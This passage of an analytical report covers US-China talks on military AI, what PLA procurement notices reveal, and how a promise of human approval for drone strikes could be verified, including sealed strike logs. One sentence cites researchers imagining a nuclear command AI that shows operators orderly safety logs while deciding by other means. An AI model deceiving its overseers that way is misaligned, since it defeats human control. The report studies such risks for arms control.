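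If Trump and Xi signed a promise to limit "autonomous weapons", officers might disagree in good faith about what it meant, with the Americans thinking it covered the gun and the Chinese thinking it didn't. Negotiators can use the glossaries to spot such misunderstandings, but not to settle which meaning a treaty should use. Two years after the first glossary appeared, Jiang was still calling for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He feared that the two countries would use identical language to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

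### The proposals of September 2026

Jiang's appeal appeared in *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), a pair of proposals that Brookings published two weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington. Sisson wrote the American proposal.

Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack would struggle to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. Jiang wanted an explicit ban on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. Jiang also wanted protection for energy, finance and health care.

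He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might react automatically to a suspicious signal, and the other country's software might classify that reaction as an attack. The programs could then attack each other several times before an officer on either side understood the first exchange. With a hotline, one government could tell the other that the operation was an accident, or that it was still investigating.

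Qi would have the two sides use such a call to report when the incident happened, what it affected, how confident they were about its source, whether someone might have faked the signals, and what they had done to contain it. They would leave the question of blame until later, which is sensible because a government that expects to be blamed may not answer.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would answer a hotline in any case. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. A hotline for events that unfold in minutes would be of little use unless Xi authorised someone in advance to answer it.

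### Did the governments listen?

Qi writes that Track II dialogues on military AI have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example. He also wants both countries to overcome bureaucratic barriers and use the experts' findings in military decisions, which suggests that they have seldom done so.

The Lima statement is the most obvious possible example of the experts influencing policy. They had been meeting for five years when Biden and Xi made it, and it matches their recommendations. But the American government had wanted the same thing for its own reasons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the declarations by the United States, Britain and France on human control of nuclear weapons. Official pressure could explain the statement without any help from the experts at Tsinghua. The experts may have made it easier for China to agree, for instance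 by explaining in Beijing that the Americans weren't setting a trap, but no dated memo or official's recollection showing this has been made public.

Government action matched expert proposals more closely in 2026. Before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, Xiao called for better communication about major AI incidents and for joint discussions of safety testing. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Six days later, the two governments announced they would set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, Bessent said they also expected to share methods of testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

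Both of Xiao's suggestions came close to official policy within months. The timing is consistent with his having influenced it, but the idea of a hotline between rivals dates back at least to the Moscow-Washington link of 1963, and Bessent could easily have thought of it without him. The paired proposals by Sisson and Jiang appeared too late to have had much effect on an agreement announced on 26 September. Jiang also wanted a line between the two militaries, whereas the governments described a channel for AI incidents in general. They have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

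### Gregory Allen's complaint about the PLA

In 2022 Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, published a commentary titled *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI: China's Military Does Not Want to Talk* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argued that Chinese diplomats and scholars were willing to discuss the risks of military AI, but the PLA turned down the Pentagon's attempts to discuss them officially, so the people who knew most about the weapons were missing from the conversation.

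The two governments have talked about AI a good deal since then. Their first official meeting on it took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue, and officials planned to hold the first meeting under Trump before Xi's visit in September.

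That meeting took place, but as part of trade negotiations. China's Ministry of Commerce announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The ministry's account, in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026), doesn't mention the PLA or the Ministry of National Defense. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". That name and Bessent's plans for sharing test methods suggest that the talks are mainly about the most advanced civilian models.

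On this evidence, Allen's observation still holds. But the PLA's own reluctance may not be the only reason for its absence. The United States sent its Treasury secretary, so a trade ministry was a natural counterpart. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department is also responsible for AI in arms control, so its diplomats would probably speak for China even if the generals were eager to.

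Chinese generals have reasons to say little about their military AI. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. If the generals agree, and also believe they are behind the American military, they will not want to describe their systems to it.

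The PLA does address foreigners on its own terms. Every year it hosts foreign officials and officers at the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing, where China's defence minister usually gives a speech. Allen reported from the 2018 forum that an executive of Norinco, a state weapons maker, had predicted that no people would fight on future battlefields. Such remarks can be revealing, but conference speakers choose their subjects and don't have to agree to discuss them again.

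At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This could prove Allen wrong, because the PLA can hardly avoid taking part in that work, and its officers might then have to discuss what they would do if a drone attacked by mistake.

Whether PLA officers agree to talk may depend more on Xi's wishes than on the PLA's. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the China specialist Kyle Chan, speaking at a Brookings event in October, stressed the need for a "green light from the top in China". This fits Freeman's account of the balloon incident. If the officers are waiting for permission, an agreement between the two leaders could change their behaviour quickly, but if they don't want to talk, further American invitations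 will achieve little.

Chan would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. He preferred standards and guidelines. Both suggestions are realistic given what the present dialogue can do, but neither would require the PLA to reveal anything about a weapon.

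### What the experts can pass on

One objection to Track II talks is that the Chinese experts neither speak for the PLA nor see its systems. According to Tong Zhao, even the Foreign Ministry's arms control chief apparently didn't know in 2019 that the PLA was working towards launch on warning. A Tsinghua professor probably knows even less about the software in an early warning centre.

The experts also have to be careful, because CISS does research for ministries and needs official tolerance to keep hosting foreigners. A Chinese participant who suspected that the PLA had automated part of its missile warning would be taking a serious risk if he told an American, so his silence is not evidence that it hasn't happened.

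The dialogues are more useful for finding out what China's government might accept. When Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, an American negotiator learns not to start by proposing one. Sun has also suggested applying the Lima principle to other strategic weapons and letting unofficial experts work out which ones. Officials can see how the other side reacts to such an idea without having proposed it themselves, and can dismiss it as a professor's opinion if the reaction is bad.

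The same freedom makes the opinion hard to interpret. Sun may have picked up the Foreign Ministry's view while working on one of its commissions, or he may have reached his own conclusion. An American could mislead Washington by reporting the opinion as China's position, or by dismissing it because Sun holds no office. A foreign participant can test the opinion by later asking Chinese diplomats the same question and comparing the answers.

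The dialogues also carry information to Beijing. An American participant can explain, for example, why an AI-enabled intrusion into a nuclear command network would look like preparation for a first strike, and a Chinese scholar can include the point in a report for the Foreign Ministry. Whether it reaches the officers who plan such intrusions depends on the ministry's relations with the PLA. Inviting defence officials as observers, as the China-Europe group recommended, would get the information to the military more directly. Even an officer who said nothing during the meeting could tell his superiors what the Americans feared, and tell the scholars afterwards if their scenario made no sense.

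## Procurement notices as evidence of what the military is building

The PLA tells foreigners very little about its military AI, but it has to tell Chinese companies what it wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once. No other public source describes the PLA's plans for AI in so much detail, but a request shows only what someone in the PLA wanted, and the product may never have worked.

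The PLA publishes these notices for domestic reasons, not to reassure other countries. It launched a procurement website in October 2005, and Jeffrey Lewis argued in *PLA Procurement Website* (2005) that the purpose was oversight, because openness makes corruption harder and helps soldiers get the equipment they need. The PLA now also uses notices to find new suppliers among commercial firms, because China's state defence companies have struggled with the technologies that intelligentization requires.

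### From requirement to award

A purchase starts when a PLA unit works out what it needs. The unit asks for offers, experts score them, and the unit picks a winner and tests what arrives. Only some of these steps leave a public record.

| Step | What outsiders may see |
|---|---|
| Planning | A notice of intent to buy |
| Setting requirements | A list of technical requirements or a research guideline |
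| Inviting offers | A tender or a request for quotations |
| Evaluation | Nothing of the scores or discussion; sometimes a penalty for cheating |
| Award | The winner, usually the price, and up to three bidders |
| Delivery and testing | Usually nothing |
| Use by troops | Nothing in the procurement record |

Weapons research has its own website, where even the requirements can be secret. The PLA Navy's *海军发布2017年装备预研创新项目指南* (2017), a guide to that year's research topics, listed 31 of them publicly, including stealth coatings for aircraft engines. The other 38, more than half of the total, were not published online, and applicants had to visit one of six offices, in cities from Beijing to Shenzhen, to read them.

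### The experts who score the bids

In April 2017 the Equipment Development Department wrote detailed rules for the experts who review early weapons research. The rules applied to a five-year plan that ended in 2020, so the PLA may have changed them since. They did not cover ordinary purchases.

Each panel normally has 9 to 13 members. At most half may come from the department's standing expert groups, and officials draw the rest at random from a larger pool of specialists. Seven of the experts first score each written proposal without knowing who sent it. For all but the smallest projects, the best applicants then present their plans to the whole panel and answer questions.

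In both rounds the department discards the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. This works well against one dishonest reviewer but less well against two. Suppose five of the seven reviewers give a proposal 70 points and two friends of the applicant give it 90. The department drops one 70 and one 90, and the remaining five scores average 74. Those four extra points could decide a close contest.

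Experts must step aside if they are part of the proposed project, work for the same legal entity as the applicant, or have another relationship that might affect their fairness. Before the second round, applicants learn who is on the panel and may object to up to three members. The panel itself decides whether to accept an objection. Each expert also signs a pledge to score independently, refuse bribes and report misconduct.

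These rules are stricter than outsiders might expect, but they leave gaps. China Electronics Technology Group, for example, has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes. If two of them are separate legal entities, an expert from one could judge a proposal from the other unless someone invoked the vaguer ground of "another relationship". The rules also don't exclude an expert who helped write the research guideline. A losing applicant can complain only to the bureau that supervised the review.

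The score sheets show what the department wanted the experts to assess. For applied research, the method and the originality of the proposal are worth 25 points each out of 100. Military usefulness is worth 10, and the other 40 points cover matters such as the schedule, the performance targets and the quality of the team. Safety, legality and human control have no points of their own, so a panel member who objected to building a drone without a way to recall it would have to mark the proposal down under another heading.

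Civilian rules require bid evaluators to have at least eight years' experience in the field and a senior professional title or equivalent, while the department's rules set no such minimum. Xinhua's *China mulls law revision to improve bidding oversight, curb corruption* (2026) describes a draft law that would also make civilian buyers publish their main reasons for choosing a winner whenever bidding is compulsory. PLA award notices typically name the winner without explaining the choice.

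An award notice shows that a panel preferred one bid, but the panel may have had reasons other than quality, because the written rules did not prevent corruption. In July 2023 the department asked for tips about violations going back to 2017, the year it wrote the rules. AFP's *Chinese military dept launches procurement corruption probe* (2023) lists collusion and favouritism among the targets. Two years later the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, disqualified 74 bid evaluation experts and 116 suppliers for offences that included bid rigging, according to The Star's *China’s military calls for tip-offs as it targets corruption* (2025). The PLA then asked for tips about air force purchases, and in August 2026 about Rocket Force purchases, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks public tips on procurement violations in elite Rocket Force* (2026).

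### What the PLA asked for

Probasco and her co-authors found the AI-related requests by searching a larger set of notices with keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which also translated them. The researchers then read a large share of the requests and checked the Chinese originals. They counted requests for anything that might support the development or use of AI or autonomous systems, including data storage.

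The study focused on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, satellites and chips to later studies. It might therefore not include a request for something like the imaginary navy drone.

| Area | Examples of what PLA units wanted |
|---|---|
| Command | Software that predicts political events from news and other open sources; control of more than 80 aircraft over more than 200 miles |
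| Sea | Tracking ships by combining data from many sensors; recognising submarines by sound; torpedoes that home in on targets better |
| Land | Spotting camouflaged people; helping missiles to tell targets from background clutter |
| Space | Working out a satellite's orbit and which way it is facing |
| Psychological operations | A library of faked video and audio drawn from sources in at least ten languages; tools to detect fakes |
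| Surveillance | Recognising people who wear masks; tracking at least 350 vehicles at once |
| Communications and cyber | Networks for drone swarms; interference with satellite signals; decoys that lure hackers |

Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and none of the 9,000 was for a major weapon system. Budgets were mostly small, and many buyers wanted delivery within three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think many of the projects were experiments. Units running such small trials may expect them to fail.

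The researchers didn't count requests by function, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so their study is better evidence of the range of the PLA's interests than of its priorities. Their statement that the PLA emphasises technologies for countering American ships and satellites is based on their impression from reading the requests. Translation adds some doubt, since the Chinese word for a military "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects. The researchers note that some space "targeting" requests may have been for ordinary surveillance.

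### Does the PLA want AI because its officers are weak?

In their summary, Probasco and colleagues state that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Later they write, more cautiously, that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in such software for this reason. They quote no request that mentions weak officers. Instead they cite an essay that Bresnick published in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2024, so the idea comes from outside the notices.

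PLA media have complained for years about the "five incapables", meaning commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. A leader who believed this about his officers might well want software that could assess a battle and propose a plan.

But other explanations fit the requests at least as well. The United States, Israel and Ukraine also use AI to support military decisions, and that can be explained without assuming their officers are weak. Much of what the PLA asked for would help even an excellent officer, who can't follow 350 vehicles at once or listen to every recording from an underwater microphone. Weak officers would also use this software poorly, because they would be less able to notice when its advice is wrong. Probasco and colleagues themselves warn that relying on it too much could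 lead to miscalculation. PLA Daily also insists that human commanders must decide, though it is an official newspaper and its claims may not be reliable.

The notices described in the study show only that PLA units want the software. A request for software that let headquarters bypass a battalion commander when sending orders, or that made him justify rejecting the software's advice, would be better evidence, but the study describes no such request.

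### Who won the contracts

In an earlier Georgetown study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. They found 3,789 organisations that had bid and 1,560 that had won at least one contract. They then credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations where they could, and looked closely at the 338 organisations with two or more contracts.

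| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The number of contracts for state-owned companies is an estimate from their total and average values and the share of their notices that gave no price.)

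Nontraditional vendors, mostly young technology companies, made up 72 percent of these organisations, but state-owned companies received 63 percent of the disclosed money. The PLA has found many new suppliers but still buys from its old ones, including China Electronics Technology Group, which alone won 90 contracts.

The new suppliers may also be less independent of the state than they look, because the study counts a company as nontraditional if it doesn't report state ownership. One of them, Sichuan Tengden, makes a combat drone that the Rocket Force has flown around Japan and Taiwan. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the company, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. The category also includes firms with few known ties to the state, but the total doesn't show how many.

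Universities won contracts too, including some not known for military work. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues think the PLA wanted to find out how reliable certain systems are. If so, the university's researchers may know more about the failures of military AI than the better-known scientists on government committees.

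### Following one notice

In July 2025 the PLA's National University of Defense Technology published its requirements for a supplier to upgrade the software that manages its graduate admissions and courses, along with a cloud platform and a way of passing data between networks. The software is neither a weapon nor AI, but the notice shows what a PLA buyer discloses and what it withholds.

Some lines carry a star, which in Chinese tenders usually marks a condition that every bidder must meet. One starred line requires the software to run on Chinese-made hardware and software. (Other PLA buyers asked for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD in 2023 and 2024.) Another gives the university ownership of all the source code. The university also reserves the right to change the data requirements during the project, so even a complete notice may not describe the final product.

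The notice specifies what users must be able to do. For example, students must be able to add and drop courses, and an administrator must be able to schedule and move them. A buyer of military software could describe an officer's powers in the same way. But the university gives its detailed programming standards only to the winning supplier, after the supplier signs a confidentiality agreement.

Suppose the navy used the same format to buy software for the imaginary drone. One starred line might require the drone to keep searching for 40 minutes after losing its radio link, and another might require an operator to confirm each target before the drone attacks. An outsider would learn that the navy expects jamming and has thought about human approval, which is more than China's diplomats have disclosed about any particular weapon.

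The two requirements conflict because an operator can't confirm a target once the link is gone. The drone might have to hold its fire until the link returned, or the rule about confirmation might apply only while the link worked. The second design would let the drone fire without human confirmation, and the detail that shows which design is required could be in the confidential standards.

Three months later an award notice lists the winning company and a price. The public record probably ends there. It doesn't show whether the company delivered the software, how many fishing boats the drone mistook for patrol craft, or whether the navy ever put the system on a ship. The navy could also have removed the confirmation step after the first trials without publishing anything.

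Real notices leave similar questions open. Northwestern Polytechnical University won a contract worth close to $167,000 for a "Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System". The title suggests that people have some part in the decisions, but it doesn't specify whether they make the final ones. The published description of the request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft doesn't specify whether the aircraft carry weapons or how many people would run the system.

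"Human in the loop" was one of the keywords McFaul and colleagues used to find AI-related awards, but neither study reports how many notices contained it. The Georgetown researchers could publish that count, which would show how often PLA buyers mention human involvement. The notices themselves would show whether the buyers meant approval of an attack or something much less important, such as a person labelling pictures.

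### Missing and disappearing notices

Neither study includes classified purchases, and the unclassified ones are a tiny part of Chinese military spending. About three-quarters of the award notices listed a price, and those contracts totalled $535.5 million over two years. Estimates of China's military spending run to several hundred billion dollars a year. Public notices also over-represent the kinds of work that the PLA is willing to offer newcomers. The missing purchases probably include most of the weapons that foreign governments worry about.

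A successful project may also disappear from view. According to McFaul and colleagues, a company that does well in a public contract may later win work that the PLA offers by invitation or to a single supplier. So if no further notices appeared for the imaginary drone's software, it might have failed, or the navy might have placed the next order in secret.

The two studies can't be combined to show how many requests led to awards. There were more than three requests for every award, but one purchase can produce several notices before anyone wins the contract, and the PLA may not publish every award. The award data also lack a batch of contracts from January to April 2023. From May to December, awards rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent (the study gives 16). This could reflect more publishing as well as more buying.

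By the time Probasco and colleagues published their study in February 2026, the requests they had collected were no longer online. Partly for that reason and partly because the documents are sensitive, they gave no references to individual requests and invited readers with questions to contact them. Other researchers therefore can't easily check quotations or translations. The study doesn't explain why the requests disappeared. The PLA may have removed them because foreigners were reading them, or it may clear out old notices regularly.

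The PLA still uses the website, since it posted its appeals for tips about the air force and the Rocket Force there. But China's military was once becoming more open. In March 2017 it declassified 2,346 defence patents and put them on a procurement site, and it added 4,038 more a year later.

Foreign researchers have lost access to some academic sources as well. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, citing rules on sending data abroad. RAND's researchers could still read Chinese military journals published as late as July 2025.

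The PLA has a reason to keep some notices public, because small companies may miss requests they can read only at a secure office. But it could ask website visitors to log in with a Chinese company's registration number, which would keep out most foreigners with little inconvenience to Chinese bidders. Researchers who want to use these notices in future would be wise to save copies as they appear.

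## Verifying a promise to keep humans in control

Suppose a state promises that a person will approve every strike by its uncrewed weapons. This promise is stricter than anything China or the United States has publicly accepted, and much clearer than "human control". Suppose the state also lets foreign inspectors into a hangar at a naval base holding 40 of the imaginary attack drones. The navy says it has added an approval step to the software, and the inspectors want to know whether the drones can still attack without approval.

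### Forty drones in a hangar

Inspectors examining a drone would expect to find a camera, a warhead, a radio and a computer whether or not it waits for an operator's approval. The physicist Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the same physical weapon can work either way, and only the control software differs. Kallenborn (2025) adds in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that people normally operate by remote control.

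Inspectors would learn more from missing parts. A drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly attacks by itself, and Kallenborn thinks the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone can't. But a modern attack drone is likely to have both a receiver and a capable chip.

A promise to keep humans in control is harder to verify than a 1987 treaty's limits on nuclear missiles, because no instrument can measure whether a program waits for a person. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

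Next, the inspectors listen to the radio traffic during a practice strike. They pick up a burst from the control station just before the drone dives. The burst is encrypted, so it could contain an approval, a weather update or random numbers, and the station's computer could have sent it automatically. Radio silence wouldn't prove a violation either, because an operator might have approved the target before launch.

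The navy then offers a demonstration. An operator approves a target and the drone attacks it. He withholds approval for a second target, and the drone circles and returns. This shows the inspectors that the drone can wait for a person's approval, but not that it always will. It might have another mode that attacks without approval and starts only after the link has been down for ten minutes or when an officer enters a wartime code. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes loitering munitions that may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks depending on the mission.

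The remaining option is to inspect the software itself, but Altmann expects armed forces to reject this as far too intrusive. If they did allow it, inspectors could still struggle to understand the software, because even well-written code can be hard to interpret and the owner may have disguised or encrypted it (Gubrud, 2014, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*).

Even if the inspectors overcome all this and find nothing wrong, technicians could load a different version of the software onto all 40 drones a few days after the inspectors leave. Satellite pictures would not show the change, and seismic sensors could not detect it as they can a nuclear test. The inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and compare it with what is on the drones at their next visit, but the navy could restore the approved version the night before.

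A ban on all armed drones would avoid most of these problems, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and the fittings that hold missiles. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect those countries to give them up.

### What the promise is worth as evidence

A promise that nobody can check may still be some evidence of what a state intends. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a state that didn't mean the promise would make it anyway.

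All the numbers in this calculation are invented. A state is "committed" if it really will have a person approve every strike, and an observer starts with a 50 percent belief that the state is committed. A committed state would make the promise 90 percent of the time. An uncommitted state would make it 80 percent of the time, because the promise is easy to make and pleases other governments.

In a group of 200 such states, half of them committed, 90 committed states and 80 uncommitted ones would make the promise. Of the 170 states that promise, 90 are committed, so a promise raises the observer's belief that a state is committed from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

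Repeating the promise adds little evidence, because a government that has decided to make it once will usually repeat it at every conference, whether it means it or not. Ten promises would raise the observer's belief to about 76 percent only if they were independent pieces of evidence.

A better signal is one that would do much more harm to an uncommitted state than to a committed one. For example, a state could let foreigners examine records of its past strikes. Either kind of state would give up some secrets, but an uncommitted one would probably also be caught breaking its promise. Expense alone isn't enough, since a lavish summit costs both the same.

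| Signal (invented numbers) | Committed states that send it | Uncommitted states that send it | Belief if the state sends it | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Access to strike records | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| The same access, among very secretive states | 12% | 2% | 86% | 47% |

The last row may be closest to China's situation. If even a sincere Chinese leadership would rarely open its military records, foreigners would learn a lot about its sincerity if it did, but almost nothing from a refusal.

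Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, such as the Lima statement by Biden and Xi, have the same weakness. In an interview described in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), the China specialist Sheena Greitens asked whether pledges to keep humans in the loop were credible or merely tactical, since it is so hard to verify any use of AI in nuclear command.

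### Rules, legal reviews and tests

Governments often limit weapons without setting up a way to check compliance. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulated had no oversight. Researchers have proposed several ways to verify limits on military AI, but each would expose something the inspected state wants to hide.

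| Tool | What it could establish | Secret the state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine and legal reviews | What the rules require and how reviewers apply them | A weapon's purpose and known faults |
| Shared test standards | How often a system fails in agreed conditions | The conditions in which it fails |
| Tamper-evident logs | Whether anyone changed the record of an approval | What operators see and how they fight |
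| Observed exercises | How weapons behave while foreigners watch | Tactics, speed and range |
| Inspections | Which weapons exist and what hardware they contain | Sensors and physical weak points |
| Monitoring of computing hardware | Whether a state is training very large AI models | The location and workload of its data centres |
| Automated reading of public documents | Whether official writing is changing | Which offices use AI, and perhaps whose |

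*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites two requirements from the US Defense Department's public directive on autonomous weapons. A weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The weapon must also finish its attack within the time they intended or, if it can't, stop or ask for more human input. An outsider who learned how a particular American drone worked could compare it with these rules. But neither rule requires a person to approve every strike, and the Pentagon decides what is "appropriate".

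Legal reviewers check, for example, whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering. They can approve the weapon with conditions or restrict its use. They could also find a drone lawful even though nobody approves its strikes, so publishing the review would support the promise to keep humans in control only if the state had added human approval of strikes to what reviewers check.

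Test standards would have to cover the operator as well as the drone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no binding standards for how states design, validate or deploy military AI. They warn that a model may do badly in places where nobody tested it, such as the tropics if engineers tested it only in Europe's temperate climate. A shared standard could require tests in both climates. But a drone that recognises ships perfectly may still attack without permission. To test human control, examiners could slip ten false targets into a list of 100 and count how many the operators reject in the time they would have in battle.

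States would be reluctant to share test results. If a navy disclosed that in the rain its drone mistakes fishing boats for patrol craft 19 times in 100, an enemy would know when to sail and what to disguise its ships as. The two sides could exchange test methods and keep their scores secret, but then neither would know whether the other had passed.

### A sealed record of each strike

In 2013 Altmann and Gubrud proposed checking human control after an attack instead of before it. ICRAC (2018), an international group of researchers concerned with robot weapons, took up the idea because proving that software has no autonomous option is "virtually impossible".

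Suppose an operator approves a target at 14:02:10 and the drone fires at 14:02:13. A "black box" at the control station stores what he saw, a video of his hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and his commander. A second black box, on the drone, records the shot and its time. The armed forces keep both records.

Computers at each end then run the records through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single bit produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The codes and times go into separate "glass boxes", which inspectors from a treaty organisation read from time to time. Months later, when the battle no longer matters, the organisation asks for the full records of some strikes, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. If a record still produces the same code, nobody has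 altered it since the strike.

Immediately after the shot, the station also sends its code to the drone, which stores it as proof that the two were in contact. The imaginary navy drone would have no such code if it attacked after jamming had cut the link. Unfortunately, neither would a drone whose link failed a second after a properly approved shot. Inspectors would have to tolerate some gaps, and a cheating state could hide strikes among them. (Drones that destroy themselves in the attack need a slightly different arrangement, in which the control station computes and stores both codes.)

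This would be cheap because armed forces already record their remote-controlled strikes. Altmann argues that the codes would be useless to a spy, though their timestamps would show how many strikes took place and when.

The method proves that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true to begin with. The operator on the video might be pressing a button that isn't connected to anything. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators orderly logs of safety checks while the AI inside reaches its recommendation in some other way. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study how states might cheat. Inspectors would also have to rely on witnesses, wreckage or online videos to find out about strikes that a state never recorded.

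China poses a more basic difficulty because it has not fought a war in four decades and has no recent wartime strikes to document. Records from exercises would show whether the equipment worked, but the first real test of the promise would come in a war, and inspectors would see the wartime records only months later.

### Exercises, bases and wreckage

Altmann proposes supporting the logs with observers at manoeuvres and inspectors at bases, which European states accepted for tanks and artillery. States would also exchange photographs and basic data on their armed drones, including the drones' size. Inspectors would then know how many weapons should be producing logs, though none of these measures would reveal the software.

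Observers at an exercise could look for drones acting too fast for a person to control them. Chinese state television has reported one operator handling 200 drones. If those drones chose separate targets within a minute, the operator would have 0.3 seconds to approve each one. Kallenborn recommends watching for such speed and scale, though he notes that drones on pre-programmed routes may look similar. The host could also slow its drones down while observers are present.

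In a war, investigators could examine crashed drones. They might recover flight records and video, or find that a drone had no receiver. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. A 2021 United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 this way, but acknowledged that Turkish weapons were capable of it. His admission made the allegation more plausible but did not show which mode the drone was in.

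China accepts intrusive inspections in some other areas. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper from the State Council Information Office, reports that China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. Inspectors can take samples from a chemical plant's tanks and pipes, which the owner can't replace within a few days.

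Inspectors must also be able to trust their instruments. Under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026, inspectors used simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects contained no nuclear material. They checked that the counters responded to a test source but did little or nothing to check their software for tampering, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). A device that reads drone logs would be much more complicated than a neutron counter.

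### Counting chips

Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than copies of a program. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared verifying limits on such models with verifying three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the AI limits need not be harder to verify than what nuclear inspectors have already managed. That preparation includes developing ways to check what chips are doing without exposing the owner's data, and setting up an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps once governments want to.

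Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring only military computing, which might worry civilian companies less. They hypothesize that a military system's computing power is a good guide to its danger, but say researchers still have to test this.

Chip monitoring could support a promise not to build a very capable military AI, but it would reveal very little about who approves a drone's strikes. The imaginary drone's software only has to recognise ships, and engineers could train it on a small number of chips. The few lines of code that determine whether the drone waits for approval need almost no computing power.

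### What a detector found in PLA Daily

Outsiders can read public documents without anyone's permission. In a pilot study from July 2026, Atkinson and O'Bryan ran 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four American official sources through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. They compared documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely used, with those from 2024, 2025 and the first months of 2026.

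The study included 329 commentary articles from PLA Daily. The table gives the average share of each document that Pangram flagged, for the five sources with the highest results in 2026.

| Source | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 25 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Daily commentary | 0% | 1% | 16% | 14% |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 1% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | 0% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
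| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 0% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| DARPA news | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% |

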